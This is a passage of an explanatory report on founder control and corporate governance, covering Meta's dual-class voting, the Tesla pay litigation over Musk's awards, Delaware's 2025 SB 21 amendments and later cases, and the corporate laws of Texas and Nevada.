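Even so, $190 million was the second-largest derivative settlement in Delaware's history, according to the California State Teachers' Retirement System, one of the plaintiffs. Zuckerberg could not use his votes to end the case, and he and his directors had to hand over records and answer questions under oath. But no judge decided whether they had breached their duty, so the next board to face such a claim has little more guidance than Meta's did. It also knows that insurance may cover the cost of a settlement.

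### What the other shareholders voted for

Investors have repeatedly asked Meta to adopt one vote per share. The 2026 proposal, from NorthStar Asset Management's pension plan, asked the board to phase out the extra votes, preferably within seven years. It received 26.5% of the votes cast for and against, based on the counts in Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026).

Meta does not publish separate results for each class, but the other shareholders' vote can be calculated from the totals. The proposal received 1,313 million votes for and 3,648 million against. Class A shares at the meeting carried 1,758 million votes, so at least 1,890 million of the votes against came from Class B shares. Zuckerberg owns nearly all the Class B shares. If he voted all of his the same way, the vote split as follows.

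| Voters | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shareholders | 1,313 million | 3,648 million | 26.5% |
| Zuckerberg | 0 | 3,418 million | 0% |
| All others | 1,313 million | 229 million | 85.1% |

The other shareholders had voted much the same way before. The Illinois state treasurer estimated that a majority of them supported a similar proposal in 2023. NorthStar put their support at 84% in 2024, in a filing reproduced in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta*, and it put their support at 88% in 2025. The board kept the structure after each of those votes, and in 2026 it again recommended voting against changing it. It argued that the structure lets Meta focus on the long term, and cited unnamed studies finding that unequal votes do not hold companies back.

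The Illinois treasurer also asked Meta to publish results by share class, which would make this calculation unnecessary. ICCR (2026), a coalition of faith-based investors, argued that Meta had identified no serious burden in doing so. The board answered that few companies with several share classes publish such results, and that shareholders already have enough information to interpret the totals. The proposal failed with 20.1% of the vote, but by the same calculation, about 65% of the other shareholders' votes were in favour.

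These votes are advisory, so the board would not have been legally bound to adopt equal voting rights even if every shareholder, including Zuckerberg, had voted for them. At a company with scattered ownership, directors who ignored an 85% vote would risk losing their seats the following year. Meta's directors do not face that risk while Zuckerberg supports them.

John Elkann, who runs the investment company Exor, won 82.7% of the vote in Meta's 2026 board election. Assuming Zuckerberg voted for him, about 55% of the other shareholders' votes went against Elkann. He had attended fewer than 75% of his board and committee meetings in 2025, which Meta attributed to unavoidable conflicts. Investors often vote against directors for poor attendance, so the votes against him may not reflect objections to how he supervised Zuckerberg.

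### Is Meta's board captive?

The test of the board's independence is whether Meta's directors depend on Zuckerberg for their seats, income or standing. As a controlled company, Meta could fill most of its board with executives, but it classes 11 of its 12 directors as independent. The independent directors meet regularly without management. They are led by Robert Kimmitt, a lawyer and former deputy Treasury secretary, who can call board meetings and put items on the agenda himself.

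Only a committee of independent directors can recommend candidates for the board. Its chair, Peggy Alford, is chief financial officer of eBay and previously held the same post at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the philanthropic organisation that Zuckerberg founded with his wife. Its other members are Elkann, Andrew Houston of Dropbox and Tony Xu of DoorDash. Two directors who joined recently, Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe and the investor Charles Songhurst, had previously served on an advisory group to Meta.

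When Meta judged its directors' independence, it considered business ties involving eight of the eleven. For example, Meta pays Stripe to process payments and Dropbox to store data, and in 2025 it bought a company in which Andreessen's firm held shares. It also used Kimmitt's law firm, though Meta's payments made up less than 4% of the firm's revenue. Meta concluded that none of these ties interfered with a director's judgment.

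Meta has the stronger argument on income. A director typically receives about $425,000 a year in cash and shares before extra fees, and new members get another $1 million in shares over four years. Those sums are large for most people, but not for a founder of Stripe or Dropbox. The commercial ties also appear to be on ordinary terms. A subtler concern is that several directors run or ran companies they founded, and may sympathise with a founder who wants to be left alone. They may also understand his business better than career directors would.

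Meta's checks are much weaker when it comes to control of board seats. Every director stands for election each year, and Zuckerberg's votes decide the result. The nominating committee can refuse to recommend someone he wants, but he can vote its members off the board. Stock-exchange rules treat directors as independent if they have no disqualifying tie to the company, even if its controlling shareholder could remove them over a serious disagreement.

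A director who disagrees can still resign. Six of the eight outside directors named in the privacy settlement have left the board. The Wall Street Journal reported that one of them, Kenneth Chenault, a former head of American Express, left in 2020 after disagreements with Zuckerberg over governance and political content. A public resignation can embarrass a chief executive, but it also removes from the board one of the people most willing to challenge him.

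More recent departures look less like protests. Dina Powell McCormick joined the board in 2025, left that December and became Meta's president. Tracey Travis and Hock Tan, the head of the chipmaker Broadcom, retired from the board in May 2026. They had been two of the three members of the committee that oversees audits, privacy and AI products. Tan had also been the director with the largest commercial tie to Meta, which paid Broadcom about $2.3 billion in 2025.

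The FTC has done more than shareholders to limit Zuckerberg's influence over the board. Its 2019 order, which runs for twenty years, requires the directors on Meta's privacy committee to be independent, and only the independent nominating committee can recommend who joins or leaves the privacy committee. These protections apply only to privacy oversight. On strategy, Meta's directors can advise Zuckerberg and may well persuade him, but they have no secure way to overrule him.

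### Who decided in 2026?

Meta planned to spend up to $145 billion in 2026, largely on AI infrastructure. That equals 72% of its 2025 revenue. Company law gives shareholders no vote on such a plan. The directors had a say, and Kimmitt wrote to shareholders that the board had actively overseen AI strategy, including investments in staff and infrastructure. The board's committee on risk and strategy, set up in June 2025, met twice that year.

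Investors could still sell their shares, and many did. Meta lost $214 billion of market value in October 2025 as investors became alarmed by its AI spending, according to NorthStar's proposal. Zuckerberg's own shares would have accounted for nearly $29 billion of that loss. The spending continued, so he evidently thought the plan was worth it. Meta (2026) reported that in the second quarter of 2026, revenue rose 28% from a year earlier, but costs rose 55% and operating profit fell 8%. The business judgment rule would almost certainly protect the board if the investment failed.

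Other shareholders had shown only moderate interest in supervising Meta's AI work. In May 2026 about 33% of their votes supported a proposal for a report on the data used to train its models, and about 21% supported one on the privacy risks of its chatbots. Both would have failed even without Zuckerberg's votes, as similar proposals would have at Alphabet.

State governments had far more effect on children's safety. In August 2026, during the second week of a federal trial in California, Meta agreed to settle claims that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive and misled the public about the risks to children. Meta, which denied the claims, put the total at about $18 billion, of which $12.7 billion would go to the states and $5.3 billion depended on TikTok and YouTube accepting similar terms (de Andres and Alacaci, *Meta agrees to pay up to $18B*, 2026). Other outlets gave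 slightly lower totals, including $17.1 billion in *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (News From The States, 2026).

The settlement also changes Meta's products. Users under 18 will have a default limit of two hours a day and a block between midnight and 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift. An independent auditor will have broad access to information and can speak directly to the states' lawyers, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). The settlement still needed a judge's approval when Meta announced it.

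Three months earlier, shareholders had voted on whether Meta should report on linking executives' pay to children's safety. The proposal won 3.4% of the total vote and about 11% of the votes other than Zuckerberg's. Directors may have influenced the settlement, because overseeing major legal cases is part of their job, but it was the states that took Meta to trial. If Meta pays the full $18 billion, Zuckerberg bears about $2.4 billion of the cost through his economic stake, and other shareholders bear the remaining $15.6 billion.

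In September 2026 Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns, while implying that the AI industry as a whole did not need to slow down (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). The delay suggests that a founder with secure control can put caution ahead of a quick release, much as Page promised in 2004 to resist short-term pressure. But Zuckerberg was also free to release the model. Directors could have objected or even dismissed him as chief executive, but he had the votes to replace them and return.

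## Tesla: a chief executive who dominated the board without a majority of votes

Every Tesla share carries one vote, so Elon Musk has none of the extra votes that protect Page, Brin and Zuckerberg. In January 2018, when Tesla's board granted him the largest pay award any listed company had offered, he owned 21.9% of the shares. Six years later, a Delaware judge found that he had nevertheless controlled the company, at least when it set his pay.

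The award gave Musk options to buy Tesla shares in future at the January 2018 price. The options came in twelve parts, called tranches, each covering 1% of the company's shares. Musk earned a tranche whenever Tesla's market value rose by another $50 billion and the company met a target for revenue or profit. Tesla was then worth a little over $50 billion and had to reach $650 billion for him to earn all twelve, which would be worth up to $55.8 billion. Tesla's advisers initially valued the award at $2.6 billion, allowing for the chance that he would miss the targets. That was still about 250 times the median award at comparable companies.

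### How the board settled Musk's pay

Richard Tornetta, a shareholder, sued Musk and the directors in June 2018. Kathaleen McCormick, who heads the Court of Chancery, tried the case in November 2022. In *Tornetta v. Musk*, McCormick (2024) traced the main terms of the award to a telephone call on 9 April 2017 between Musk and Ira Ehrenpreis, the chair of the board's compensation committee. Musk proposed fifteen tranches of 1%, one for each $50 billion of growth.

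The committee did not see any terms until three months later. Its consultant's slides listed some smaller awards but put a value only on Musk's proposal, which remained the working assumption until November. Musk then asked for a tenth of the company on a different count of its shares, which he thought was less. Tesla's lawyers worked out that it was more, about 17% on the original count, so he lowered his request. At trial he described this as "me negotiating against myself".

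Musk also set the pace. His staff initially planned for the board to approve the award within about a month, and when the consultant asked for more time, Ehrenpreis refused. The work slowed only when Musk wanted it to. He changed the timetable or the terms shortly before six of the ten meetings at which directors discussed the award.

A slide at one of those meetings included the question of whether Musk needed more pay, given the shares he already owned. McCormick found no evidence that any director ever discussed it. Because Musk was running several other companies, directors also planned to ask him whether he would commit a certain amount of time to Tesla, but nobody did. Tesla's general counsel, Todd Maron, testified that asking would have been like "saying goodbye to Elon".

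Maron had been Musk's divorce lawyer. Antonio Gracias, who led the committee's work with Ehrenpreis, had been Musk's friend for about two decades, took family holidays with him and had interests worth more than $1 billion in his companies. Ehrenpreis said of the talks with Musk, "We were not on different sides of things." Robyn Denholm, who later became Tesla's chair, had no personal tie to Musk but eventually made $280 million by selling options she had received as a director. Of the six directors who voted on the award, only Linda Johnson Rice had no tie that troubled the court.

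### Control without a majority

Under Delaware law, anyone with more than half the votes is a controlling shareholder. A smaller shareholder can be one too if they have the same power in practice, over either the whole company or a particular transaction. Judges consider all the person's sources of influence together, including the size of their stake, their position in the company and their ties to the directors. McCormick's finding that Musk had control covered only the 2018 award.

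Musk's shares gave him an advantage in any vote. Because many shareholders do not vote, opponents would have needed about 71% of the other shares to defeat him. But McCormick gave more weight to Musk's position inside Tesla, where he was chief executive, chairman and, by reputation, founder. He had stopped Tesla accepting Bitcoin after the board had approved it. Under a 2018 settlement with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock-market regulator, a lawyer had to approve some of his public statements. But Musk decided which ones to submit, waited as long as he saw fit and posted them if he heard nothing.

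McCormick called Musk a "Superstar CEO", a term from legal scholarship for a chief executive whom directors, investors and markets believe to be uniquely valuable. This belief gives the chief executive more power whether or not it is true. Directors who hold it fear driving the chief executive away, so they hesitate to refuse requests even when they have the votes to do so. A board can become captive this way even if nobody threatens to remove its directors.

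Because Musk controlled the transaction, McCormick applied the entire fairness test. The award had required the approval of shareholders other than Musk and his brother Kimbal, who cast 73% of their votes in favour. If that vote had been informed, Tornetta would have had to prove that the award was unfair. However, Tesla had told shareholders that the committee members were independent, and had deleted the April call from its account of the negotiations after including it in at least four drafts. Musk and the directors therefore had to prove that the award was fair.

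The defendants argued that shareholders had given up about 6% of the company for $600 billion of growth. McCormick answered that Musk's existing shares already earned him more than $10 billion for every $50 billion of growth, or about $131 billion over the full $600 billion, without any award. Musk had also testified that he would have stayed at Tesla even if shareholders had rejected the plan. In January 2024 McCormick ordered rescission, which cancels a transaction and puts both sides back where they started. That seemed practical because Musk had not yet exercised any of the options, and the defendants had not proposed a smaller, fair award.

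### The second vote and the reversal

Tesla asked its shareholders to approve the same award again. On its campaign website, *CEO Performance Award*, the company argued that "one judge's opinion" should not overturn the decisions of millions of stockholders. This time it sent shareholders McCormick's full opinion and a report by a newly appointed independent director, according to JD Supra, a legal news service. About 72% voted in favour in June 2024, according to *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Shareholder Democracy in Musk Salary Dispute* (2025), a press release from the Washington Legal Foundation, an advocacy group that sided with Tesla.

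The 2024 result suggests that shareholders would have approved the package in 2018 even with the missing information. It is weaker evidence that the price was fair, because in 2018 shareholders were deciding how much to offer for future work. By 2024 Musk had met all the targets, and many shareholders may have felt that Tesla should keep its promise, or feared what he would do if it did not.

McCormick refused to change her ruling. She held that the defendants could not use a new vote as a defence after losing at trial (Katten, *Delaware Corporate Law at an Inflection Point*), and that Tesla's description of the second vote was misleading.

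The Delaware Supreme Court restored the award on 19 December 2025. All five justices agreed that rescission was the wrong remedy, according to *Delaware Supreme Court Restores Musk's Tesla Compensation*, an analysis by the law firm Paul Weiss. Cancelling the award could not put Musk back where he started, because it would have left him unpaid for years of work. The growth in his existing shares did not count as payment, since he had acquired them before 2018. It is possible to agree with both rulings, because McCormick had considered whether Tesla needed to offer the award to keep Musk, while the Supreme Court considered what Tesla owed him once he had met the terms.

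The justices might have accepted a partial cancellation, but they held that Tornetta, not the defendants, had to propose one. He had asked only for rescission, so the court awarded nominal damages of $1. It also cut his lawyers' fee from $345 million to about $54.5 million.

The Supreme Court did not decide whether Musk had controlled the award or whether it was fair. The justices had "varying views" on those questions, so McCormick's findings stand without their endorsement. The reversal also suggests that a shareholder may prove a case too late to get the money back, if a court can cancel an award only while the work done for it can still be undone. Tornetta sued less than three months after the first vote, about two years before Musk earned his first tranche, but Musk had met every target by the time McCormick ruled.

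### The move to Texas

Musk responded to McCormick's ruling by urging companies to leave Delaware, and in June 2024 Tesla's shareholders voted to move its legal home to Texas. The Tornetta case stayed in Delaware. Other shareholders had also sued there shortly before the move, over issues including alleged insider trading and Musk's focus on artificial intelligence. After Musk's lawyers and Tesla's accused McCormick of bias, she reassigned these cases by drawing Scrabble tiles from a bag, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk Beats Lawsuits Filed in Delaware Just Before Texas Move* reported. The new judge dismissed them because Tesla's bylaws now require derivative suits to be filed in Texas, where state law lets the company bar such suits by anyone holding less than 3% of its shares.

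### The award of 2025

In November 2025, while the 2018 award was still before the Supreme Court, shareholders approved a much larger one with over 75% of the vote. The new award would be worth nearly $1 trillion if Tesla reached a market value of $8.5 trillion, according to *Tesla Shareholders Approve 2025 CEO Performance Award* (2025), a newsletter from the pay consultancy Meridian Compensation Partners.

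The new award again has twelve tranches, each of about 1% of the company, and each pairs a market value with an operating target. The market values run from $2 trillion to $8.5 trillion. The operating targets include 20 million vehicles delivered, 10 million active subscriptions to Tesla's driving software, 1 million robotaxis in service and 1 million humanoid robots delivered. Others are levels of annual profit before interest, tax and similar items, rising to $400 billion. Musk can vote the shares in a tranche as soon as he earns it, but he must stay at least seven and a half years before he owns any outright.

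Musk's voting power was central to the negotiation. In January 2024 he wrote that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics without about 25% of the votes, and that he would otherwise prefer to build products elsewhere. In July 2025 he told investors that he wanted enough control to keep Tesla on a good course, but not so much that they could not remove him if he went "crazy". That October he said he did not want to build a "robot army" and then lose his influence over it.

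At the time of the vote Musk owned about 13% of Tesla. The options the Supreme Court restored a month later could take him to about 20%, and the full 2025 award to about 29%, if Tesla issued no other shares. To see what this does to the chance of removing him, suppose that holders of 75% of all shares vote, a turnout that reproduces McCormick's figure of 71% for his 2018 stake. If Musk has a fraction *v* of all the votes, his opponents need this fraction of the other votes cast:

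0.375 / (0.75 − *v*)

| Musk's voting power | Share of other votes needed to defeat him |
|---|---|
| 13% | 60% |
| 20% | 68% |
| 25% | 75% |
| 29% | 82% |

These figures partly support Musk's account. With 25% of the votes, he could keep his allies on the board against a modest majority of the other shareholders but not against a large one, which is roughly what he said he wanted. With 29%, the majority needed to remove them would be larger still. Shareholders might also have to win more than one election, because only three seats on Tesla's staggered board were up for election in 2025.

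The takeover argument is less convincing. Almost no bidder could buy a majority of a company worth more than $1 trillion. The extra votes mainly protect Musk from Tesla's existing shareholders, who would have to remove him if he went "crazy". The directors could dismiss him sooner, but in 2018 they were unwilling even to ask how much time he would give the company.

The targets also don't reward safety. Musk gains a vote for each share he earns by selling robots and increasing Tesla's value, no matter how carefully the company builds the robots. His power over Tesla would be greatest once it had a million robots in the world, when a mistake in choosing who controls them would matter most.

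### Indispensability as bargaining power

The board defended the award by arguing that Tesla needed to keep Musk. Tesla (2025) told shareholders that "we must retain and incentivize Elon Musk" to carry out its plans. Shortly before the vote, Denholm warned them that Musk might give up his executive position if they rejected the award, and that the company could lose significant value without him. Much of Tesla's share price rests on expected profits from robots and self-driving cars, and many investors expect those profits because they trust Musk to produce them.

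ISS and Glass Lewis, which advise large investors on how to vote, recommended rejecting the award, as they had in 2018. In reply, Tesla (2025) pointed out that its market value had risen twentyfold since March 2018. Investors campaigning against the award said that Musk's existing shares, worth tens of billions of dollars, were incentive enough. They also objected that most directors had close ties to him and that the plan gave those directors wide discretion over how to apply it.

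Much of this disagreement is about how likely Musk was to leave. Suppose his departure would reduce Tesla's value by $400 billion. If directors see a 25% chance that he will leave unless they pay him, refusing has an expected cost of $100 billion, and an award that costs the other shareholders $80 billion looks worthwhile. If the chance is 1%, the expected cost of refusing is only $4 billion, and the same award is a huge overpayment. McCormick concluded that Musk had no intention of leaving in 2018, but by 2025 he had publicly raised the possibility.

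If Musk left, he would bear $52 billion of that $400 billion loss through his 13% of the shares, which is a good reason to doubt his threat. But he could take his ideas to SpaceX, where he holds most of the votes, so Tesla's directors could not be sure that he was bluffing. A chief executive in that position can win more pay by seeming willing to leave, even if every director is honest and most shareholders agree with the directors.

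A board can weaken this kind of threat by preparing a credible successor, which reduces the loss if the chief executive leaves. McCormick found that Tesla had not identified a possible successor to Musk before 2021. The 2025 award requires him to help develop a succession plan, but only as a condition of earning the last two tranches.

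## Delaware's 2025 amendments and the competition between states

Tesla could leave Delaware because US companies choose which state's company law applies to them. Under the internal affairs doctrine, courts apply the law of the state of incorporation to relations among shareholders, directors and officers. A company with all its offices in California can incorporate in Delaware by filing papers and paying a yearly tax. To reincorporate in another state later, it generally needs board and shareholder approval.

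About two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are incorporated in Delaware. Its Court of Chancery has specialist judges and no juries, and more than a century of rulings helps lawyers predict its decisions. Franchise taxes and fees bring the state roughly $2 billion a year, between a quarter and a third of its general budget. The largest companies each pay at most $250,000 a year in franchise tax, so Delaware would lose only about $25 million a year if a hundred of them left. The larger danger is that founders and their lawyers stop choosing Delaware for new companies.

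### The rulings that alarmed controllers

McCormick's ruling against Musk's pay in January 2024 was one of three decisions that year that made controlling shareholders uneasy about Delaware. In February the Court of Chancery struck down an agreement that required the board of Moelis & Company, an investment bank, to get approval from its founder, Ken Moelis, before making most important decisions. The court held that a company could give a shareholder that much power over its board only in its charter, not in a private contract.

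Many other companies had similar contracts, and the legislature responded within months. Since August 2024, Delaware companies have been able to sign such agreements without amending their charters. The state's Supreme Court overturned the Moelis ruling in January 2026 because it found that the shareholder had sued too late.

The ruling with the widest reach involved Match Group, an online-dating company that had separated from its controlling shareholder, IAC, on terms some shareholders called unfair. Since 2014, a controller buying out the other shareholders could avoid the entire fairness test by using both an independent committee and a vote of the unaffiliated shareholders. Many lawyers believed that other kinds of deal needed only one of the two. In April 2024 the Supreme Court held that any deal giving a controller a special benefit needed both to avoid that test, and that every committee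 member had to be independent.

SpaceX and Tesla moved their incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, and The Trade Desk, an advertising-technology company, moved to Nevada. Dropbox, the games company Roblox and the travel site TripAdvisor also moved to Nevada in 2025, and Meta considered leaving Delaware. Fenwick's *Delaware Proposes Significant Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* notes that companies with controlling shareholders were especially likely to leave or think about it.

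The governor signed Delaware's response, Senate Bill 21 (SB 21), 36 days after its introduction on 17 February 2025. The state's bar association, which usually prepares changes to company law, did not draft the bill. The Senate passed it by 20 votes to 0 and the House by 32 to 7. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026) describes a widespread view that the bill was meant to win back companies thinking of leaving. According to Potter Anderson, a law firm that later defended SB 21 for the state, officials also stressed the need to protect franchise revenue.

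Companies kept leaving Delaware after SB 21. Later in 2025, the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said it was moving to Nevada, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase chose Texas. That brought the number of prominent companies that had left or announced a move since the start of 2024 to at least eight, few compared with the hundreds of large companies that stayed.

### Who counts as a controlling shareholder

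Unlike ordinary shareholders, controlling shareholders owe fiduciary duties to the other shareholders. Before 2025, a judge could weigh all of a shareholder's sources of influence and find that they had control even with a modest stake, as McCormick did with Musk. The Delaware General Assembly's *Senate Substitute No. 1 for Senate Bill No. 21* (2025), known as SB 21, replaces that open-ended inquiry with three tests, and a shareholder must meet at least one to count as a controller.

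Under Delaware's 2025 amendments, a shareholder counts as controlling if it holds a majority of the votes in director elections or has a right, by contract or otherwise, to bring about the election of most of the board. A shareholder with neither counts as controlling only if it holds at least a third of the votes and has authority to manage the company, and the two together give it as much power as a majority holder would have.

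Zuckerberg, with 60.8% of Meta's votes, is a controller. Page and Brin each have less than a third of Alphabet's votes, so they would count as controllers only if an agreement or understanding between them made them a "control group". Musk, who held 21.9% of Tesla in 2018, would not have been a controller. He would not become one with the 29% that the full 2025 award could give him, even if Tesla had stayed in Delaware. He would still owe duties as a director and chief executive, but a shareholder could no longer argue that his influence over the board made him a controller.

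Some law professors argued that the older definition survives alongside the new one, so a dominant shareholder below one-third could still be subject to the Match rule. *SB 21, § 144 and Controlling Stockholders* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) calls that claim "jaw-dropping". The statute's text favours critics of the claim, since only someone who meets the amended section's criteria is a controlling shareholder for the purposes of that section.

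The new tests for control can also cover investors who don't want to be treated as controlling shareholders. In October 2026 the Court of Chancery considered the buyout of R1 RCM, which handles billing for hospitals, by a group that included its largest investor. Legal 500's *Delaware's New Safe Harbor Statute* (2026) explains that the investor held about 29.4% of the shares, plus warrants (rights to buy more) that would have taken it to 35.7%. The court did not count the shares covered by the warrants. But a contract that let the investor nominate most of the board, and required R1 to make reasonable efforts to get those nominees elected, was enough to meet the test for control. The plaintiffs did not also have to show that the investor had influenced the deal.

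### One deal under the old law and the new

Suppose a founder has 60% of a listed company's votes and also owns a battery maker worth $400 million. The company buys the battery maker for $500 million. A committee of three directors approves the price, but one of them has close ties to the founder. The company does not ask the public shareholders to vote.

Under the Match ruling, a shareholder who sued would probably get to trial. The founder would have to prove that the process and price were fair, because the public shareholders had not voted and the committee was not fully independent. If the judge valued the battery maker at $400 million, the founder could owe the company $100 million. Even a fully independent committee would only have moved the burden of proof to the shareholder.

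Under SB 21, the same deal can avoid court review of whether its $500 million price was too high. The board must have determined that all three committee members were disinterested, and the committee must have had the power to negotiate and reject the deal. If the court later disagrees about one member, the approval still counts as long as the other two knew the material facts and approved the deal in good faith and without gross negligence.

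| Approval the founder obtained | Under the Match ruling | Under SB 21 |
|---|---|---|
| None | Founder must prove fairness | Founder must prove fairness |
| Committee of three, one not independent | Founder must prove fairness | Protected if the other two properly approve |
| Fully independent committee | Shareholder must prove unfairness | Protected |
| Informed public vote | Shareholder must prove unfairness | Protected |
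| Both committee and vote | Business judgment rule | Protected |

SB 21 also changed when the founder must agree to a vote by public shareholders. Under the old rules, the founder had to agree to both procedures at the outset to get the benefit of the business judgment rule, so the vote could not become a bargaining chip. Now the vote condition only has to be in place when the company submits the deal to shareholders. *Delaware Enacts Important Corporate Law Reforms* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025) notes that the legislature dropped the requirement to commit at the outset even for going-private buyouts.

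Under the old law, defendants facing the entire fairness test seldom won before trial, so a shareholder with a weak case could still get a settlement. If the battery maker had been worth $500 million, the founder might have paid several million dollars to end a suit over a fair deal. The new law removes much of that cost by relying on two directors to refuse a bad price, even though the founder can vote them off the board.

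### Presumed independence and fewer records

Much therefore depends on how a court decides whether directors are disinterested. Courts must now presume that a listed company's director is disinterested if the board finds that the director is independent of both the company and its controller under the stock exchange's rules. A shareholder needs "substantial and particularized facts" to overcome the presumption, and showing that the controller nominated or elected the director is not enough by itself. Zuckerberg's votes decide who sits on Meta's board, which is the most obvious reason to doubt its directors' independence, but a shareholder could not overcome the presumption on that ground alone.

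*Ayers v. Foley*, decided in June 2026, extended the presumption beyond SB 21's protections for approved deals, which lawyers call safe harbours. A shareholder of Fidelity National Financial, a title insurer, challenged a $50 million share grant to its founder and chairman. *Delaware's First Read on the DGCL Section 144 Safe Harbor*, by Bouchard, Darby and colleagues, explains that the Court of Chancery also applied the presumption when deciding whether the shareholder had to ask the board before bringing a derivative suit. Directors' ties to the chairman through shared board seats and joint investments in sports teams did not overcome it. The claim over the grant failed, but a claim over the directors' own pay survived because people who set their own pay clearly have a personal interest in the decision.

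Shareholders also have access to fewer records when gathering such facts. They can still inspect formal records before suing, including board minutes, papers given to directors and the questionnaires directors complete about their independence. To get emails or texts, they must generally show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are essential. If the company has no minutes, the court can order it to produce the closest equivalent.

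Minutes seldom record the most revealing exchanges. Andreessen's texts to Zuckerberg and Musk's telephone call with Ehrenpreis came to light through litigation. Shareholders can still demand messages and question witnesses once a case is under way, but they need enough evidence to get that far, and a careful company can keep its formal record free of anything that would help them.

### The constitutional challenge

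Thomas Rutledge, a shareholder of the renewable-power company Clearway Energy, sued six weeks after SB 21 became law. Clearway had bought an interest in an Idaho wind project from its majority shareholder in 2024. The price was initially $107 million and rose to $117 million by closing. A committee had approved the deal, but shareholders did not vote on it. Rutledge said the company had overpaid, and he asked the courts to strike down the provisions that would now protect the sale.

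He mainly argued that the state constitution guarantees the Court of Chancery its traditional power to do equity, and that the legislature had taken part of it away by forbidding remedies for approved deals. All five justices of the Delaware Supreme Court rejected this in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC* (February 2026). Justice Gary Traynor accepted that the legislature could not remove a whole category of cases from the Court of Chancery without providing an adequate remedy elsewhere. But the Court of Chancery still hears claims of disloyalty and decides whether a deal meets the conditions for protection. The legislature had changed the rules the court applies, as it had done many times before. In the 1980s, for example, it let companies excuse directors from damages for carelessness after the Supreme Court had held directors personally liable.

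Rutledge also objected that SB 21 covered deals completed before it passed, unless a suit was pending by 17 February 2025. He claimed a property right in his lawsuit under the old law. The justices answered that he could still sue, and that expecting the law to stay the same did not give him a property right. Even if he had lost such a right, the law needed only a reasonable connection to a legitimate aim.

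The ruling did not settle how much protection shareholders have left. SB 21 preserves suits over breaches of a company's own charter and over devices meant to block a takeover or a change of directors. But CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Delaware’s Revised DGCL § 144* (2026) points out that shareholders usually investigate before suing, and a deal may close in the meantime. If they sue early enough to seek an injunction to stop the deal, they may have to post a bond to cover the company's losses in case the injunction proves wrong, and a large bond could keep them from suing at all.

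### What good faith still requires

The statute requires directors to act in good faith and without gross negligence, and this requirement can prevent a deal from qualifying for the safe harbours. In August 2026 the Court of Chancery refused, at least at the start of the case, to apply them to the sale of Whole Earth Brands, a maker of sweeteners. According to the complaint, its chief executive leaked confidential information to the bidder, his father's company. The board found out and put him on leave, and he resigned as chief executive. But he remained a director, regained access to confidential papers without any safeguards and kept leaking, while shareholders were told that he had been excluded from the sale process.

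The judge, Lori Will, called this an "extreme scenario" and found that the board might have been grossly negligent. Debevoise's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Significant Ruling on Amended Section 144* (2026) reports that most of the directors still escaped the suit because the company's charter excused them from damages for carelessness. A deal can therefore lose its legal protection even when the charter shields most of the directors who approved it. The judge also rejected a challenge to the independence of a director whom an interested person had paid more than $12 million over about ten years of doing business together.

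A case about founder control came two months later. Matthew Prince and Michelle Zatlyn, who founded the internet-services company Cloudflare, hold shares with ten votes each. Their combined voting power had fallen from a peak of 60% in 2021 to 50.3% in June 2026, and at past rates they would have lost their majority by December. Cloudflare proposed to exchange their shares for a mix of low-vote shares and preferred shares with extra votes, and to create non-voting shares. The founders could have kept selling stock without losing control, much as Page and Brin wanted to in 2012.

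The committee that approved the plan had hired its own lawyers and bankers and met eighteen times in six months. Two of its three members knew Prince well. One had attended his wedding and spent a Thanksgiving with him, and the other had taught both founders at Harvard Business School. The judge, Travis Laster, nonetheless thought the plaintiffs were unlikely to overcome the presumption that the members were disinterested.

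Laster blocked the plan anyway, on 16 October 2026, because the plaintiffs had a reasonable chance of proving that the committee had not acted in good faith. National Law Review's *In re Cloudflare* describes bankers' notes about needing to "figure out the narrative" and ensure that the founders got something. After Prince said he "loved" one structure, the committee pursued only that one. Committee members, the founders and friendly directors also used Signal, a messaging app, and set messages to delete themselves, some after one day. Laster inferred from the committee members' conduct that they were trying to satisfy the founders. Under the test he applied, directors must actually believe that a deal is best for the company and its shareholders, whatever their reason for approving it.

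This ruling came before the plan took effect, so the court avoided the difficulty of undoing an arrangement years later, as in the Tesla case. The ruling may not last, because in November Laster allowed Cloudflare to seek an immediate appeal. Mayer Brown's *Cloudflare* (2026) says the Supreme Court will consider whether the older test of good faith still applies under SB 21, and whether courts should judge the committee as a whole or each director separately.

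The answer may affect Meta, which has revived the plan to create non-voting shares that it abandoned in 2017. Rutz (2026) reported in *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court* that the court had set a January hearing in a dispute over the plan. Under the Match rule, Zuckerberg would have needed the other shareholders' approval to avoid the entire fairness test. If SB 21 covers the plan, as Laster found it covered Cloudflare's, approval by an independent committee acting in good faith is enough. The good-faith requirement would then be the main obstacle, and a narrow reading of it would make it much easier for Zuckerberg to keep control.

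### What Texas and Nevada offer

Texas changed its corporate law in May 2025, while trying to attract companies from Delaware. A listed Texas company can now bar derivative suits by shareholders who own less than a minimum stake, which it can set as high as 3%. At a company worth $1 trillion, 3% is $30 billion of shares, which hardly anyone holds except large index-fund managers and the founder. Delaware sets no such minimum for ordinary companies.

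Texas also wrote the business judgment rule into its statutes for listed companies. To win a claim against directors, a shareholder must prove fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's legal powers. Directors who approve an absurd price after a careless process can therefore defeat a claim if the shareholder cannot prove that they meant to do wrong. A specialist business court has heard large company disputes since September 2024, but it has far fewer precedents than Delaware's.

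A separate Texas law lets some listed companies restrict shareholder proposals. To make a proposal at a company that adopts the limits, an investor must hold $1 million of shares, or 3% of the votes, for at least six months and solicit the holders of at least 67% of the voting power. Federal rules have traditionally let someone who has held $2,000 of stock for three years put forward a proposal. If Meta moved to Texas and adopted these limits, anyone proposing equal voting rights would have to solicit Zuckerberg, since all the other shareholders hold only 39.2% of the votes. SpaceX has combined the Texas rules with mandatory arbitration.

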